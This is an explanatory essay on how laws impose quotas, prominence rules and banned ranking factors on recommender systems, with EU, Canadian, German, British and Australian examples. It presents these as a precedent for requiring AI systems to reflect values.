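# Quota and Prominence Rules for Ranking Systems as a Precedent for Imposing Values on AI

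## What ranking systems optimize and why legislatures intervene

A ranking system is software that scores items for a user and determines which of them appear and in what order. Social media feeds, search results, streaming menus and online ad auctions all use ranking systems. The company that runs the system normally chooses what it maximizes, such as clicks, viewing time or purchases. Some legislatures now add their own requirements. They may require a streaming service to offer domestic programs, a television manufacturer to put public broadcasters where viewers will find them, or an advertising platform to give people an equal chance of seeing an ad for a flat. A mandated objective is a goal or limit that a law, a regulator or a court settlement imposes on a ranking system.

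These rules now interest people outside media law because some governments also require AI models, including chatbots, to reflect certain values. Ranking rules provide an earlier record of what happens when a legislature turns a value into a software requirement.

### How a ranking system works

The philosopher Étienne Brown's *Recommended Selves* (2026) describes how recommender systems work in four stages, following Thorburn, Bengani and Stray's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022). The platform first removes items that break its policies. It then narrows the remaining items, often millions, to about 500 candidates that might plausibly interest the user. Next, it scores each candidate and sorts the list by score. Finally, it re-ranks the list as a whole, for instance so that one creator does not fill the entire screen.

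X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its code, so its scoring step is unusually easy to follow. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces posts through the 2025 version. When a user opens the main feed, the system gathers some 1,700 posts and drops any older than 48 hours. For each post, a model predicts 15 probabilities, such as the chance that the user will like, reply to or repost it. The score is a weighted sum of these probabilities. By default, the code then multiplies the score by 0.75 if the user does not follow the author, and by 0.75 again if the post is a reply. The code that X released in May 2026 has a newer prediction model but keeps the weighted sum, with negative weights for reactions such as blocking the author (X, 2026).

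Changing the weights in a ranking system can change which post ranks higher, even when the predictions of what the user will do stay the same. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that the version of the system X published in 2023 gave a predicted reply a weight of 13.5 and a predicted like a weight of 0.5. Suppose one post has a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so that these two reactions contribute 0.5 × 0.20 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.235 to its score. A second post with a 5% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply gets 0.295 and ranks higher. The weights X published in August 2026 cut the figure for replies to 5.0. If the like weight stays at 0.5, the scores become 0.150 and 0.125, and the first post ranks higher. Li and Gao distinguish predicting a reaction, which is a forecasting task, from setting its worth, which is a judgment the platform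 makes. A legislature that wants a different feed mostly disagrees with that judgment.

Users' responses to the list then become training data for the next one, and this loop can produce odd results. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a 2022 campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, in which celebrities recorded clips telling viewers to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform added a small bonus to the clips' scores for a randomly chosen group of users, and removed it for each user once a clip had appeared. During the campaign week, late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for weeks afterward.

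Luo and colleagues suggest that the system had been showing some people less celebrity content than they wanted. Their responses to the clips revealed this preference, and the system then showed them more. Random assignment makes the rise in use hard to dispute. The explanation is less certain, though the later shift of people's feeds toward celebrity material is consistent with it. No law required this campaign, but content promoted under a legal duty would affect later recommendations in the same way wherever users' responses retrain the system.

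### Objectives and constraints

The quantity a system maximizes is its ranking objective. A constraint is a condition the ranking must satisfy whatever it costs in the objective.

Suppose a streaming menu has three places, and the service expects a certain viewer to watch three foreign films for 60, 55 and 50 minutes and the best domestic film for 30. A system that maximizes minutes shows the three foreign films. If the service changes the objective by adding a ten-minute bonus to every domestic film's score, the best domestic film rises to 40 but still comes fourth, so the menu stays the same. If the service instead adds a constraint that one place in three must go to a domestic film, that film replaces the third foreign film, and predicted viewing falls by 20 minutes.

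A bonus above 20 would have had the same result for this viewer, but perhaps not for the next one. With a bonus, somebody decides how much viewing time the value is worth and accepts whatever exposure follows. With a constraint, somebody decides the exposure and accepts the loss of viewing time. The sleep campaign used a bonus, and only 18.48% of the users in the boosted group received a reminder clip, against 2.26% of the others. (About a third of the users in the sample never opened the app at those hours.)

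### Quotas, prominence and discoverability

A quota requires that a stated share of a catalog, schedule or set of recommendations be qualifying content, meaning content that meets the legal definition. A prominence rule requires that qualifying content or services be easy to see or reach on an interface. Discoverability is the degree to which people come across content, whether or not they are looking for it. Québec's *Bill 109* (2025), which became law in December 2025, defines discoverability as being available online and able to be found easily, "in particular by a person not searching for it".

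The three do not always occur together. A service could fill a third of its catalog with qualifying films but never put one on the home screen, which would satisfy a catalog quota but do little for discoverability. A public broadcaster's app could appear in the first row of a television menu without any quota being in force. The Québec act covers both possibilities by letting the government set shares and regulate how platforms recommend, promote or display the content.

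Unlike removal, both kinds of rule leave the whole collection available, but the difference is smaller than it first looks because a screen has a limited number of places. In the example above, the 50-minute film is still in the catalog, but this viewer will probably never notice it. The Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the Prioritisation of Public Interest Content Online* (2021) recommends that states make public interest content more prominent, but concedes that raising some content obscures the rest and that governments could use the technique for propaganda.

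A transparency duty is different because a platform can meet it without changing the ranking. The European Union's Digital Services Act, for example, requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language. Outsiders may also learn less from disclosure than they hoped. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where X's running code depends on something the company left out of its public release, including the actual values of 30 ranking weights. X published that code voluntarily, so the gaps are not evidence of a breach, but they show how much of a ranking can stay hidden even when the code is public.

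### From the schedule to the feed

Broadcasting was easier to regulate than online ranking because a television channel has only 24 hours a day to fill and shows everyone the same program at the same time. A quota on hours therefore determines much of what appears on the screen. Must-carry rules require cable companies and other networks to transmit certain channels, and channel-order rules reserve good positions in the electronic program guide, the on-screen list of channels. Eleonora Mazzoli and Damian Tambini, in a post republished by the media law blog Inforrm, treat all of these rules as earlier ways of deciding which content should be easier to find, a question that online services have reopened.

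In the United Kingdom, public service media (broadcasters with a legal duty to provide certain content, such as the BBC) held their TV guide positions under a code from the regulator, Ofcom. These positions were valuable. *The Politics of Content Prioritisation Online* (Mazzoli, 2023) reviews studies which found that a channel's reach, the number of different people who watch it, falls sharply between the first and fifth places in the guide and more gently from the sixth. Mazzoli treats position as one influence among several, which seems right.

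Viewers then moved to apps, on-demand menus and feeds, which the guide rules did not cover. Mazzoli wrote in 2023 that none of the British guide regime applied online. Legislatures began to extend the old rules piece by piece. The EU's revised audiovisual directive of 2018 allowed member states to secure "appropriate prominence" for services of general interest, but the Council of Europe noted in 2021 that few had done so. The law developed even more slowly for social networks, search engines and news aggregators. Rozgonyi's *Accountability and platforms' governance* (2023) found only one European law, Germany's Interstate Media Treaty, that held these services to account for how they prioritize content.

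Broadcasting rules do not fit streaming menus and feeds exactly. A must-carry rule is fairly close to a duty to make an app available on every television set, and a tile in the top row can replace a channel number. Quotas are harder to adapt. A broadcast schedule is the same for every viewer, but a personalized menu can average twenty percent qualifying programs across all users while showing some of them none. A feed has no fixed positions to reserve, because the system builds a new list each time the user refreshes it.

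### The reasons for intervening, and the objection

Québec's reason for intervening is cultural. When he introduced the bill, Culture Minister Mathieu Lacombe said that "the more digital technology advances, the more our culture recedes", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Quebec targets streaming giants with new bill on French-language content* (2025). The act's preamble adds that what young people watch, hear and read affects their attachment to the Québec nation. This is a political judgment, and measurement comes later, since the minister must report at least every three years on how available, discoverable and widely consumed French-language content is. The BBC, which would be a main beneficiary of prominence rules, has made a more commercial version of the argument. Mazzoli quotes its claim that prominence brings viewers, viewers sustain funding, and funding pays for British programs.

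A second reason to intervene is to keep citizens informed. The Council of Europe argues that giving trusted news a better position can counter disinformation and help restore confidence in public information, including health messages. Rozgonyi considers public service media the leading candidates for prominence. Austria's public broadcaster helped fund her research, but she also points out that some governments have captured their public broadcasters, and that a prominence rule in those countries would spread propaganda.

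Equal opportunity comes up mainly with advertising for housing and jobs. A ranking system may divide its audience by race or sex without anyone intending it. Brown notes that recommenders can infer such traits as a side effect of looking for patterns, and that Black users of Netflix reported in 2018 that its film suggestions seemed tailored to their race. If an ad system does the same with housing, some people won't hear about flats they could have applied for.

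The standard objection to intervention is that ranking already serves what people want, because it is based on what they click and how long they watch. On this view, a domestic drama sits in fourth place because the viewer would probably rather watch something else, and moving it up replaces the viewer's taste with the legislature's. IRIS Special (2023), a European series on media law, calls the danger "media paternalism" and asks who should decide what the public interest is.

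The objection is serious, since a ranking system has at least some evidence about the individual viewer and a parliament has none. But that evidence is ambiguous. Brown imagines someone who stops at a video for twelve seconds. They may have enjoyed it, found it eye-catching but a waste of time, or hated it, or their spouse may have started talking to them. The system records twelve seconds in every case. Brown also cites an experiment by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, who offered people phone limits that were hard to override. About 78% set binding limits and kept using them to the final weeks without being paid to, and the experiment cut screen time by 22 minutes a day. Many people evidently watch more than they would choose to in advance. The score was also never a pure record of taste, as X's change to the reply weight shows.

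None of this justifies a quota. Clicks are a poor measure of what viewers want, but that does not show that viewers want more domestic drama, and Brown himself would fix the problem by asking users what they want and giving them more control. The better defense of these rules is that a society benefits from a shared language, a common stock of news or fair access to housing in ways that individual viewing choices don't reflect, even though many viewers would choose otherwise. People can reasonably reject that claim, or accept it and disagree about how much viewing pleasure to give up for those benefits.

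### Imposing a value, and Goodhart's law

"Imposing values on AI" here means that a law, regulator or court requires an automated system to serve a goal people consider important, whether or not the company running it would have chosen that goal. The phrase does not imply that the software holds values, and it excludes companies' own choices, such as the sleep campaign or X's weights. The question is what reaches the user when a law requires an optimizing system to respect a contested value.

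The answer is uncertain because a ranking system can't work with "culture" directly and needs something it can count. Lawmakers and engineers therefore settle on a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for the value, such as the producer's nationality in place of cultural expression. Proxies are subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once it becomes a target. Clicks are a fair sign of interest until publishers learn that clicks bring distribution and start writing headlines to collect them. The sample scoring formula that Brown reproduces addresses this with a heavy deduction for items that look like clickbait. A legal target creates the same incentive. If the producer's nationality earns a film its place on the menu, a streaming service has a reason to look for the cheapest film that qualifies.

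## Deciding which content counts

Before a ranking system can favor Canadian films, somebody has to decide which films are Canadian and record the answer where software can read it. A legislature picks a proxy for the value it wants to promote, and the law turns that proxy into a criterion with a threshold. A public body, or sometimes the streaming service itself, then checks films against the criterion. The result goes into the film's catalog metadata, for instance as a field that reads "Canadian: yes". The ranking code identifies Canadian films only by that field, so a mistake or compromise at any earlier step affects what viewers see.

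The European Union and Canada label individual works, mostly by who made them. Germany labels entire channels and apps and gives more weight to what they broadcast.

### European works

The EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive defines "European works" for the quotas it imposes on broadcasters and streaming services. Under Article 1, a work must be made mainly by authors and workers who live in eligible countries. It must also meet one of three conditions: producers established in those countries made it, they supervised and actually controlled its production, or they paid most of the cost of a co-production that no outside producer controls.

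The definition has no test of story, setting or language. A thriller about Chicago, made in English by a French producer with a mostly Belgian crew, is a European work, while a film about Marseille made by a Los Angeles studio with a Californian crew is not.

British works still qualify after Brexit because the eligible countries include both EU members and European states that have joined the Convention on Transfrontier Television, a 1989 treaty of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU. The United Kingdom joined that treaty in its own right, so leaving the EU did not affect its membership. Turkish and Swiss works can qualify in the same way. The directive's one condition is that the country must not discriminate against works from EU member states. Co-productions made under treaties with countries elsewhere can also qualify.

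Whether counting British works as European is a loophole depends on the quota's purpose. A British drama helps keep American studios from dominating European screens about as well as a Danish one does. But a streaming service could fill much of its European share with British series and do little to sustain smaller languages such as Danish. The directive also creates no central office to certify works, so services generally classify their own catalogs and national regulators check them.

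### Canada's points

Canada's broadcasting regulator, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), has long awarded points when Canadians fill a production's main creative jobs. A program generally needs six points out of ten to count as Canadian. Broadcasting Regulatory Policy 2025-299 (CRTC, 2025) replaces this test with one that uses a percentage and a longer list of jobs, but the CRTC will apply the old test until new regulations come into force.

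A live-action production can now earn up to 14 points. The director, screenwriter and showrunner (the creative lead of a series) count for two points each. The other eight points go to the two lead performers, the director of photography, the production designer, the picture editor, the composer, the heads of costume, make-up and hair as a group, and the visual or special effects directors. People, not AI, must fill these positions. If a production does not use a position, that position's points are left out of the calculation.

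The pass mark depends on how much of the copyright Canadians own. If they own more than half, the program needs 60% of its possible points, a Canadian director or screenwriter, and at least one Canadian lead. If they own between 20% and 50%, it needs 80% of the points, and both the director and the screenwriter must be Canadian. If they own less than 20%, it cannot qualify. A Canadian company must also produce the program, and at least 75% of the spending on services must go to Canadians, with a similar rule for post-production.

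The CRTC gives the example of a production with nine possible points. A Canadian director, screenwriter and first lead earn it five points, or 55.6%, and it fails. Hiring a Canadian composer as well brings it to six points, or 66.7%, and it passes if Canadians own most of the copyright. A bonus point would have the same effect, because it raises the score but not the number of possible points. Up to three bonus points are available, for using mostly Canadian songs, adapting a Canadian book or other written work, and having Canadian characters and settings.

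Netflix, Amazon and Paramount opposed any requirement that showrunners be Canadian, and Netflix pointed out that two of its Canadian productions, *Wayward* and *North of North*, had involved non-Canadian showrunners. The CRTC decided to award two points for a Canadian showrunner without making the position mandatory.

The number of points *Wayward* needs to qualify depends on who owns its copyright. If the series uses every scored position and Canadians fill all of them except showrunner, it earns 12 points out of 14, or 85.7%. If Canadians own most of the copyright, it needs only nine points and could lose three more. If they own half or less, it needs 12, and replacing a Canadian editor with an American would lower its score to 78.6% and disqualify it. The bonus for characters and settings could not make up the difference, because much of the story takes place in a fictional town in Vermont.

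Even this detailed test leaves some cases unclear. One passage in the CRTC's appendix awards the screenwriting points if at least 80% of the screenwriters are Canadian, but a note a few lines later requires everyone involved in developing the screenplay to be Canadian. A series with nine Canadian writers and one American would get two points under the first rule and none under the note.

### Germany's public value list

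Germany's Interstate Media Treaty, an agreement among the federal states, requires smart TVs and similar interfaces to make certain services easy to find. The treaty itself gives public broadcasters this prominence. Private services have to apply for it to the state media authorities, which supervise private broadcasting. To qualify, a service must make a particular contribution to the diversity of opinion and content in Germany.

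The authorities set out seven criteria in die medienanstalten's *Q&A Public-Value-Bestimmungsverfahren 2024/2025* (2024):

- the share of airtime for news about politics and contemporary history
- the share for regional and local information
- the balance between the service's own productions and those of others
- the share of programs accessible to people with disabilities
- the ratio of trained staff to trainees among those who make the programs
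- the share of European works
- the share of programs for young audiences

The sixth criterion makes the EU's proxy part of the German one, but neither that criterion nor the accessibility criterion applies to radio or local services.

Applicants supply the figures in a sworn statement, and a false statement can lead to prosecution. They can leave criteria blank, but they get no credit for those. A joint commission of the authorities weighs all the information together and decides.

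Even measuring a share of airtime requires many smaller decisions. Applicants subtract commercial breaks and teleshopping from the total, but not product placement or split-screen advertising. Contemporary history counts as beginning around 1900. A documentary with acted scenes still counts as a documentary. Music on the radio counts as an outside production unless the station makes it, for example with its own band.

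Most applicants have succeeded. *Public Value Content Selected*, a page by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports 325 applications and about 290 admissions in the first round. *Public value determination procedure for content discoverability on user interfaces completed* (Etteldorf, 2025) counts 320 admissions in the second round, 73 of them nationwide services and the rest local, regional or state-wide. It says this is 49 more than before, which implies 271 in the first round. On either figure, more than four in five first-round applicants were admitted, so the process did little to narrow the field, though services with poor prospects may not have applied. The media authorities read the large number of successful broadcasters as a sign that the industry needs better discoverability. It may equally mean that the label is easy to apply for and worth having.

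Admitting a service to the list is separate from deciding where it ranks. According to Morrison Foerster, the authorities planned to list the first group by contribution to public value, highest first. They also drew up a joint list with the public broadcasters that recommended an order for interfaces to use, although the European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the treaty does not require one. They recommended an order again in 2025. Their full list of private services, published in May 2026, is in alphanumeric order (die medienanstalten, *Gesamtliste der privaten Angebote gem. § 84 Abs. 5 Satz 1 MStV*, 2026).

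Two disputes have tested who can get onto the list. The teleshopping channel QVC failed to get on in the first round and sued. A court in Düsseldorf ordered the authority to reconsider, partly because of procedural errors, but QVC appealed because it wanted a ruling that the authority should have listed it. It argued that it produced everything in-house and in Germany, employed qualified staff and had invested in accessibility. The Higher Administrative Court of North Rhine-Westphalia rejected the claim on May 27, 2026, according to *Teleshopping channel has no right to greater visibility* (Schmitz-Berndt, 2026). The court found that QVC fell short on political news, regional information and programs for young people. It reasoned that the rule exists to help journalistic programs that compete at a disadvantage with popular, advertising-heavy ones. QVC may still appeal to the Federal Administrative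 Court.

Nearly all of QVC's strengths were in how it makes programs, and its weaknesses were in what it broadcasts. Simply adding up points might have let the strengths offset the weaknesses. The counting rules for the later round would be even harder on such a channel, because they subtract teleshopping from its airtime, which leaves almost nothing to measure.

The other dispute concerned a company, unnamed in the published decision, whose platform combines its own programs with other broadcasters' channels. It wanted the label for its own programs only. The media authority refused because users could reach those programs only through the wider platform. The company argued that this penalized it for also carrying the public broadcasters ARD and ZDF, since a rival that offered equivalent programs and no one else's could apply. In September 2025 the Munich Administrative Court declined to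 order the authority to decide again while the main case continued. Its ruling, *Keine Grundrechtsberechtigung für ausländische juristische Personen* (VG München, 2025), treats the company's own programs as an inseparable part of the platform.

### Industry or culture

Critics often object that the European and Canadian definitions reward the location of an industry in the name of culture. The objection has considerable merit. The CRTC calls its framework "a powerful cultural policy tool and a catalyst for Canadian employment", and the 75% spending rules clearly serve employment. A series about Vermont can earn all the points for staffing if its crew is Canadian. But a film with a foreign director and a foreign screenwriter fails even if it is a thoroughly Canadian story set in Winnipeg, because no number of bonus points can replace a mandatory position.

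The proxy can also exclude work it was meant to count. Canada's separate test for songs on the radio traditionally gave one point each for the music, the artist, the place of recording and the lyrics, and required two. Bryan Adams, one of the country's biggest stars, co-wrote the songs on his 1991 album *Waking Up the Neighbours* with a non-Canadian producer, Robert John "Mutt" Lange, and recorded largely abroad. The songs earned only the artist point, so they did not count as Canadian. After a public row, the CRTC changed how it treated co-written songs.

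Defenders of staffing tests reply that judging content is worse, because an official who decides whether a story is Canadian enough becomes a kind of editor. Several organizations told the CRTC that cultural criteria were too subjective, and the Indigenous Screen Office said such criteria would restrict Indigenous storytelling. An association of French-speaking producers argued that a content test is also unnecessary, since having Canadians in the key creative positions already guarantees a Canadian viewpoint. That claim seems too strong, because those Canadians can be hired to make a show about any country.

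IATSE, a union of stage and screen workers, answered that other countries use cultural criteria that anyone can verify, such as the story's setting and the characters' language. This persuaded the CRTC to create the bonus point for characters and settings. To earn it, a drama must identify all its lead characters, up to five, as Canadian or as members of First Nations, Inuit or Métis in Canada. The synopsis must center on or include these characters. The whole story must take place in an identified Canadian location, and a series must meet these conditions in every episode.

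An official can check all of this without judging artistic merit, but only because the test is crude. A police drama earns the point if its leads are Canadian and it is set entirely in a recognizable Toronto. A film about Canadian soldiers in France does not, and neither does a family saga that opens in Beirut and ends in Montréal. A content test objective enough to keep the state out of editing is another proxy, and like the others it can miss the content it was meant to identify. Keeping the point optional limits the damage, since a production can qualify without it.

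Germany's criteria suggest that the choice is less stark than either side claims. They reward kinds of content, such as news and local information, regardless of the opinions expressed. In the QVC case, the court held that the authority had no discretion and reviewed the criteria in full, which gives rejected applicants some protection against favoritism. But someone still has to decide what counts as news, and an overall assessment is harder to predict than a score.

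### Items, providers and whole services

The schemes also differ in what they label. Canada and the EU label individual items, so a service can promote one film and not another. This requires a decision about every title and a definition of "item". Under the new Canadian rules, a series can qualify if at least 60% of its episodes reach the threshold and the series reaches it on average. The episodes below the threshold then count as Canadian too, provided they meet certain minimum requirements.

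A label can instead attach to a provider, as when German law favors the public broadcasters by name. This is by far the easiest label for software to apply, but the provider may stop deserving it. The British dispute over which news providers are "trustworthy" also arises from labeling providers, and Rozgonyi's warning about captured public broadcasters applies to this approach.

Germany's public value label for private broadcasters covers a whole service, such as a channel or an app, so a few hundred entries are enough for the entire country and nobody has to classify individual programs for the interface. But a channel that qualifies through its news also gets a better position for its quiz shows. The authorities allow a channel to advertise its public value status but forbid it to use the status to promote a single program. The label lasts about three years, during which the schedule may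 change. NLM's *Jetzt für den Public-Value-Status bewerben*, a call for applications from Lower Saxony's media authority, told existing holders that their status would lapse in summer 2025 and that they had to apply again.

Whether a scheme labels whole services or individual items can decide the outcome before anyone looks at the content. The company in the Munich case might have had programs worth promoting, but the authority labels services, and the company had no separable service to submit. Under an item-level scheme, it would not have needed one.

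### From certificate to metadata

A ranking system can use a certificate only if the information reaches the catalog, and in Canada it often does not. The Canadian Media Producers Association, Apple and the telecom company TELUS told the regulator, the CRTC, that no trusted source links the standard identification numbers for films and programs to their Canadian certification status. These numbers, issued under the ISAN and EIDR systems, work rather like a book's ISBN. They identify the program in a file but do not show whether the CRTC has certified it.

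The CRTC (2026) reached a similar conclusion in more cautious terms in its May 2026 policy on discoverability, Broadcasting Regulatory Policy 2026-95. It found that Canadian companies do not use the identifiers universally and that the identifiers lack some of the information needed to promote and measure Canadian content. Several companies said they receive no accurate data on certified programs and therefore decide for themselves what to promote as Canadian. The CRTC warned that, as a result, titles in a service's Canadian recommendations may not meet the legal definition.

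A service might mistakenly put an American series shot in Vancouver in its Canadian row, or leave out a certified Canadian drama because it is set in space. Either mistake can be made in good faith, but a service that classifies its own catalog has little reason to look for a stricter reading of the rules.

"Canadian" has more than one official meaning, so a yes-or-no field would not solve the problem. The CRTC's new definition accepts 20% Canadian copyright ownership, while the federal tax credit requires a Canadian production company to hold all of the copyright for 25 years. The CRTC's own test has also changed. A small documentary in which Canadians fill three of four one-point positions could pass the new test with 75%, but it would have failed the old one, which required a perfect score from productions with so few positions. A reliable tag would have to record who certified the program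 and under which version of the rules. The Ontario Library Association reported missing data in other categories too, namely language, Indigenous content and community programming.

The CRTC plans a voluntary working group to agree on definitions, trusted sources and verification procedures. Amazon, Apple and Google warned that metadata duties could be burdensome for companies that operate in many countries, though Amazon offered to join the group. The CRTC is also building an open database to help identify Canadian songs.

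Because the data are so poor, the CRTC decided that industry-wide discoverability targets would be premature, and it will instead set commitments for each company. In August 2026 it confirmed that it would go ahead with the streaming rules despite American objections, but it had not yet settled the dates (Karadeglija, 2026, *CRTC to go ahead with implementing Cancon streaming rules U.S. opposes*).

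## The forms a legal requirement takes

Once officials have decided which films or channels qualify, a law must specify what companies have to do with them. Legislatures have tried at least five kinds of requirement, which differ greatly in how much they let the company decide.

| What the law specifies | Example | Who must comply | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A factor the ranking may not use | US airline display rules, 1984–2004 | Reservation systems owned by airlines | All other factors and their weights |
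| A share of the catalog | The EU's 30% quota for European works | Streaming services | Which titles to stock and, mostly, where to show them |
| A place on the screen | TV home-screen rules in Britain and Australia | Companies that make TVs or run their menus | Little in Australia, more in Britain |
| A result | Canada's Online Streaming Act | Broadcasters and streaming services | The method and, for now, much of the measurement |
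| A risk to reduce | The EU's Digital Services Act | Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | How serious each risk is and what to do about it |

### Banned ranking factors

In the early 1980s, American travel agents booked flights on computer terminals that airlines supplied. American Airlines owned the largest system, Sabre, and United owned the next largest, Apollo. Both systems listed flights from many airlines but favored their owners' flights. Agents made most bookings from the first screen, so a high position was worth a lot of money. Robert Crandall, American's president, told Congress in 1983 that this advantage was the competitive reason for creating the system.

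The Civil Aeronautics Board, then the federal airline regulator, responded with rules that took effect in November 1984. A system's operator could not order the flights in its main display by any factor "directly or indirectly relating to carrier identity". The operator could use other criteria if it applied them consistently to all airlines and routes. It also had to tell anyone who asked which criteria it used and how much weight each one had. Airlines challenged the rules, but a federal appeals court upheld them in 1985.

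The ban left engineers a lot of freedom. They could rank flights by journey time, for example, but they couldn't add 30 minutes to every flight by a rival airline. With that penalty, a rival's five-hour flight would count as five and a half hours and drop below a flight by the system's owner that took five hours and twenty minutes.

The word "indirectly" was hard to apply. Systems commonly ranked a connection on a single airline above one with a change of airline. Many passengers prefer to stay with one airline, but the criterion also favored airlines with large networks, including the ones that owned the systems. In 1997 the Department of Transportation, which had inherited the rules, required each system to offer at least one display without this preference.

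Most of the rules ended on January 31, 2004, and the ban on biased displays ended six months later. By then the large American airlines had sold their stakes in the systems, which removed much of the motive for bias, and many travelers were booking on websites that the rules did not cover. The department brought back a weaker version of the ban in 2016, prohibiting undisclosed bias by ticket sellers.

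A ban on using a particular factor in ranking works best against a known abuse by a known party. It does not guarantee any particular result, so an airline with slow flights could still appear on the fourth screen. Such a ban would do little for a legislature that wants people to see more domestic drama, because a ranking that ignores nationality may still put domestic drama near the bottom.

### Shares of the catalog

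Article 13 of the EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive addresses the result more directly by requiring streaming services to make European works at least 30% of their catalogs and to "ensure prominence of those works". The directive binds governments, which must write the duty into national law for services established in their country. Netflix has its European base in the Netherlands, so it answers to the Dutch regulator for the quota, even for the catalog it shows in France.

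The first half of the duty is precise. In guidelines issued in 2020, the European Commission advised regulators to count titles, not hours, and to treat one season of a series as one title. A service has to reach 30% in each country's catalog. Governments must exempt services with a low turnover or a small audience, and the Commission suggested how to set those limits.

A service can therefore calculate exactly what it must do to comply. If 240 of its 1,000 titles are European, it can reach 30% by adding 86 European titles (326 of 1,086) or, without buying anything, by removing 200 non-European ones (240 of 800). Neither step changes the ranking code, so the quota mainly constrains the people who license films, and the engineer who orders the home screen may not know about it.

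The second half of the duty, prominence, does concern the engineer, but the directive never defines the term. A recital, one of the explanatory notes that precede a directive's binding articles, gives examples: a section for European works that viewers can reach from the home page, a way to search for such works, their use in the service's advertising, or a minimum share of European works among the titles promoted with banners. A search filter helps only people already looking for European films, while a share of the banners reaches everyone who opens the app.

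France is stricter about the catalog. Under a 2021 decree, which kept the shares from a 2010 decree, services established in France must make 60% of their catalogs European and 40% originally French-language. French rules have been less exact about the home page. The 2010 decree required services to reserve a "substantial proportion" of it for European or French-language works, and to present those works with pictures or trailers instead of titles alone.

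France's quotas do not apply to Netflix, because a service is subject to the quotas of the country where it is established. France instead requires large foreign services to invest part of their French revenue in European and French production, which the directive allows.

Article 13 still applied in this form in December 2026. In June, a committee of the French National Assembly adopted two draft resolutions, one on revising the directive and the other on changing the definition of a European work (Burnod, *Assemblée nationale / Directive SMA*, 2026). The Commission had planned to propose a revision in the third quarter of 2026. On November 23, one of its vice-presidents announced a delay to the first quarter of 2027 (Satellifacts, *Directive SMA*, 2026). The last revision took two and a half years from proposal to adoption, and governments then had almost two more years to change their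 laws. At that pace, new quota rules would reach streaming services in about 2031.

### Positions on devices

A smart TV usually shows a row of apps before any program. The company that runs this menu may be a television manufacturer or a technology firm, and it can sell the best places. Position duties reserve some of that space for particular services.

EU law permits such duties but does not require them. Article 7a of the same directive, which contains the "appropriate prominence" option, lets each government decide which services are of general interest and who must promote them. Ledger (2026), in *Reform of AVMSD*, calls the provision vague and "essentially incomplete". Ledger wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank, with support or input from two media regulators, a broadcaster and TikTok. France has used the option, and its duties apply to interfaces sold or leased to more than 150,000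 users a year or used by more than 3 million people a month.

The United Kingdom's Media Act 2024 regulates "television selection services", the software people use to choose between apps on a smart TV or streaming stick. Once the government designates such a service, its provider must offer the public broadcasters' apps, such as BBC iPlayer, and give them "appropriate" prominence. A parliamentary committee had asked for "significant" prominence, but the government kept "appropriate". The Act requires Ofcom, the media regulator, to issue a code of practice on how providers can comply.

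The Act does not specify whether the BBC's app has to be first in the row or merely somewhere in it. The code is supposed to supply that kind of detail, and Ofcom can revise it without a new statute. As of June 2026, two years after the Act passed, the duties had not yet taken effect, and companies were still waiting to learn which of them would be covered. Ledger reports that Ofcom had proposed designating 15 services, on the basis that a service needs at least 700,000 active users to be covered.

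Australia's rule is more mechanical. Since January 2026, manufacturers of new smart TVs and similar devices have had to include the apps of the free-to-air broadcasters and display them on the home screen. An inspector can check much of this by turning on a new television. The rule covers only new devices, so it will reach households slowly, as they replace their old ones.

Position duties have two limits that catalog quotas do not. First, they govern where an app appears, so they do not affect what the viewer sees after opening it. A television can list BBC iPlayer first while its owner spends most evenings on YouTube, whose recommendations the rule does not cover. Second, the viewer may move the app. The European Media Freedom Act, a 2024 EU law, requires companies that run media interfaces to let people customize them. A reserved place is then only a default, though many people never change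 their defaults.

### Outcome commitments

Canada's Parliament chose to regulate results and leave the method to companies. The Online Streaming Act of 2023 lets the CRTC impose conditions on how services present programs to the public, including how discoverable Canadian programs are. But it prohibits conditions that would require "the use of a specific computer algorithm or source code".

This protects companies less than it may appear to. The CRTC cannot order a service to add ten points to every Canadian film's score, but the clause does not mention targets. If the CRTC required Canadian films to receive a fifth of home screen impressions, the service would almost certainly have to change its ranking to comply, though it could choose how. Ian Scott, then the CRTC's chair, told a Senate committee in 2022 that the CRTC did not want to manipulate a company's algorithm itself, but would want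 the company to manipulate it to produce a particular outcome.

So far the CRTC has set no such target. The CRTC's *The Path Forward* (2026), the May policy that also dealt with missing metadata, defines discoverability much as Québec's act does and asks everyone in the broadcasting system to work toward three outcomes:

- People have access to a full range of Canadian and Indigenous content and services, and can find them easily.
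- Services present and promote this content prominently.
- Companies measure its availability, prominence and consumption openly, along with the effect of their own efforts.

The examples attached to these outcomes are more specific. To meet the second outcome, a service could put Canadian films in its ordinary comedy and thriller rows. The CRTC says Canadian content should not be confined to sections about Canada, so a single "Made in Canada" row would not be enough. It also says Canadian services should be at least as visible as comparable foreign ones, and suggests that platforms reserve a percentage of their prominent advertising space for Canadian services. The examples are not compulsory, and a company may propose something else.

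The framework has four stages. The May policy completed the first by setting the outcomes. In the second, each company will propose concrete commitments, which the CRTC will turn into "tailored conditions of service", binding rules for that company alone. Each company will also have to measure how discoverable and how widely watched Canadian content is, as a baseline for later figures. In the third stage, companies report on what they did and whether it worked, and the CRTC can change the conditions if it did not. The fourth is a review of the whole sector, at which the CRTC may set common requirements. The CRTC expects to hold the first review after three years of measurement and reporting.

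This is close to what the foreign streaming services wanted. They told the CRTC that they already make Canadian content easy to find. They opposed detailed rules, but said they would prefer any rules to be tailored to each platform. Other participants asked for much firmer measures, such as priority for Canadian programs on landing pages and in search results, or buttons for Canadian services on remote controls. The CRTC held back partly because of the poor metadata and partly because there is no accepted method for measuring availability and visibility across platforms.

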